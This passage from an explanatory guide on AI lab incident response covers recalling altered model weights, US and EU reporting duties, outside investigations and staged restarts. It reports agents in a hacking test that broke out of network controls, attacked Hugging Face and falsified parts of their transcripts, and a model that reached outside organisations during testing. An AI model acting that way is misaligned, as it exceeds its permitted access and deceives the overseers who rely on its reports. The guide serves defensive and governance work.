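4. **Find the copies.** Alder searches for compressed and fine-tuned versions, and contacts their publishers and any cloud company that offers the model.
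5. **Tell users how to clean up.** The instructions depend on what the intruder changed.

If a template was altered, users need to replace the model and review anything important it did for them, especially if it was running as an agent. If the altered files could run code, users should also disconnect the machines that loaded them and replace every credential on those machines. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with altered weights has to start again from a clean copy.

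Hashes won't identify every bad copy. A volunteer who compressed the altered model produced a new file whose hash is on neither of Alder's lists. Alder should publish the correct template as text so people can compare it with the one in their file.

Alder also has to keep its account on the platform, so that a stranger can't register the name.

Download counts are a poor measure of the recall's progress, because automated jobs may download the same model many times. Alder can instead track the copies it finds. Suppose it finds 80 republished versions, and the publishers replace 68 within a week. Alder then asks the platform to block or label the other 12. It leaves the warning on its website permanently, because someone may start using an old copy years later.

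### Legal duties to report stolen or altered weights

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report what both laws call a critical safety incident. They define it in nearly the same words, according to the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Four kinds of event count:

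- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, **if it results in death or bodily injury**
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
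- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Theft or alteration of weights therefore does not count on its own. If a foreign government copied a lab's most capable unreleased model, the lab would not have to report it under the first category until someone was hurt.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
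|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing that it happened, or having good reason to believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |

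New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, can be penalized up to $1 million the first time it fails to report and up to $3 million after that.

The first report can be short. Both states ask for the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished. Both laws also exempt these reports from public records requests.

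The laws can apply even when a theft injures nobody. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, and must follow what they publish. If an intruder got in because a lab had ignored its published rules, the lab could have broken the law even if the breach was not a reportable incident. Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith, which gives labs another reason to qualify an early notice carefully.

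### The deadlines for a discovery on 20 July 2026

Suppose a lab covered by SB 53 discovered on 20 July 2026 that an intruder had stolen its weights, and that someone had already used them to cause an injury. The lab would have had until 4 August to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If more people were in imminent danger, it would have had to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 21 July. The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would have fallen on 23 July, but that law was not yet in force.

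The theft would not have required a report in either state if nobody had been injured. If someone then used the stolen weights to injure a person in November, the theft would become reportable at that point. California's 15-day reporting period would start when the lab discovered that the theft had led to an injury, and by then investigators might have lost most of the useful records.

The actual discovery of 20 July is harder to classify. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale the laws describe, so only the category on deception could plausibly apply. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, and they had broken out of OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents were taking a hacking test. But the test was meant to make them attack assigned targets, not mislead OpenAI, so a regulator could argue that the exception does not apply.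 The regulator would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because reports are confidential, the public might never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Alder's lawyers should list its trigger and deadline on a one-page sheet, along with those in the EU AI Act and its code of practice. They should not assume that any of these rules requires an injury, as California's does. The sheet should also cover personal data laws and contractual deadlines, since the RAISE Act adds to a developer's other duties.

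Alder's own rule can be simpler than the law. It reports any confirmed theft or alteration of its unreleased weights to the authorities within 72 hours, whether or not anyone has been hurt, because a government can do little about a stolen model it doesn't know about.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

The EU AI Act requires companies that build the most advanced models to study and limit those models' dangers. Its rules for these developers already applied in July, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August, 13 days after OpenAI's discovery.

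The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

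Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The European Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers both companies' incidents. Some lawyers argue that it does because the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The case for exemption is arguably weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the research model that led the attack. If the lawyers are right, the law would not cover some of the riskiest runs, since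 labs often turn off safeguards for tests.

### Letting outsiders investigate

The July investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a useful precedent for outside review, though OpenAI kept considerable control over it. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

| Subject | What OpenAI and the investigators agreed | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
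| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Left out the earlier training runs and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Topics | The agents' behaviour | Left out OpenAI's response and its planned fixes |
| Data | A more complete set of transcripts on the third visit | The investigators had to revise earlier work |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Only 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version |
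| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | Paid for the AI analysis of the transcripts |

The late data corrected an important mistake. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that a name appearing throughout the message board referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. They obtained the fuller data because they had pointed out the gaps in their second private report, and OpenAI invited them back to fill those gaps.

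The investigation was worth doing because its account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face differed from OpenAI's first notice, and because it measured how many agents took part and how often they falsified transcripts. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which few companies would show to outsiders during a crisis.

The investigation can't settle whether OpenAI responded properly, because that question was outside its scope. The investigators also acknowledge a conflict of interest. They depend on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them to investigate. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

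The agreement did include a good safeguard against misleading redactions. The report opens with a statement from the investigators on whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions without an explanation in the text, and they wrote that it had not. Alder should offer the same safeguard and give its reviewers a wider scope. They would choose the dates, receive the full data on the first day and examine Alder's decisions as well as its models. Alder could remove only secrets in categories agreed beforehand, such as working credentials and personal data.

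### When to resume work

OpenAI's quick restart of its hacking tests on 7 July had let agents back onto the internet. After 20 July it restarted in stages.

OpenAI first paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided for each type of work whether to resume it. The strictest requirements applied to all hacking-related work and to its Astra models. On 18 August, much of the Astra work had yet to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

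Approving each type of work separately is slower than lifting one general ban, but it prevents approval of low-risk work from being used to justify restarting dangerous work. OpenAI kept its main hacking test switched off and did not automatically allow even the less risky ones to resume.

It also makes sense to restart safety work first, because a lab needs the results to decide what else can restart. But the lab should not treat this work as harmless, since the test that led to the July attack was a safety evaluation.

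OpenAI's two August posts list many safeguards but not the standard each one must meet, so outsiders can't tell how the company decides a job is ready. Alder would use these tests.

| Question | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intruder's access gone? | Try the old tokens and a token signed with the old key | Every system refuses them |
| Are the files genuine? | Compare models, data, graders and container images with known-good copies | No unexplained differences |
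| Can a run get out? | Start a harmless program that tries every known route | No connection succeeds, and each attempt raises an alert |
| Will someone stop a bad run? | Break a serious rule on purpose, without warning the on-call staff | They pause the run within the deadline |
| Do others still need a warning? | Check the list of notices | Everyone who has to act has confirmed receipt |

The first test often catches mistakes. For example, staff may replace a signing key on the main servers but miss an old server that still accepts the previous key, and a list of completed tasks would not show this.

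Alder then restarts in four stages: work that needs no network access, small training runs, normal training and finally hacking tests. Each stage lasts at least three days and needs the usual approval from two people. If a test fails, Alder returns to the previous stage and finds out why before trying again.

If the delay leaves a quarter of Alder's 4,000 chips idle for nine days at $3 per chip per hour, it costs 1,000 chips × 216 hours × $3 = $648,000. Managers will feel pressure to skip a stage, so they should agree before an incident on the tests and the minimum times.

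### A three-hour exercise

Alder can check whether its plan works by rehearsing it on a test model that nobody uses. Only the organiser knows the script. The exercise starts late on a Friday, with the usual incident lead unavailable.

| Time | What the organiser does | What staff have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Emails Alder's public security address to report a changed chat template | Someone on call reads it within 30 minutes and names a lead |
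| 0:30 | Waits | Staff compare the template with the known-good copy and save the altered one |
| 1:00 | Reveals that a thief copied the publishing token | Staff save its access records, cancel it and show that it no longer works |
| 1:30 | Plays the platform's security contact, but ignores the first email | Staff reach the organiser by phone and get confirmation |
| 2:00 | Asks for a public notice | Staff write one that lists what they don't know, and work out every legal deadline |
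| 2:30 | Reveals that the change happened three weeks earlier than staff thought | Staff correct the notice and identify everyone else they have to warn |
| 2:50 | Demands that publishing resume at once | The approver refuses until the tests have passed |

The organiser records how long each task takes and where staff get stuck. Finding a missing phone number or an untested backup is a good result for an exercise, because Alder can fix it on Monday. The new date at 2:30 is probably the hardest part, since staff have to admit their notice was wrong while still dealing with everything else.

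Alder should repeat the exercise every six months with a different scenario, such as stolen weights or an attack by its own agents. If the same task fails twice, a senior manager should take responsibility for fixing it, and staff should rehearse it again within a month.
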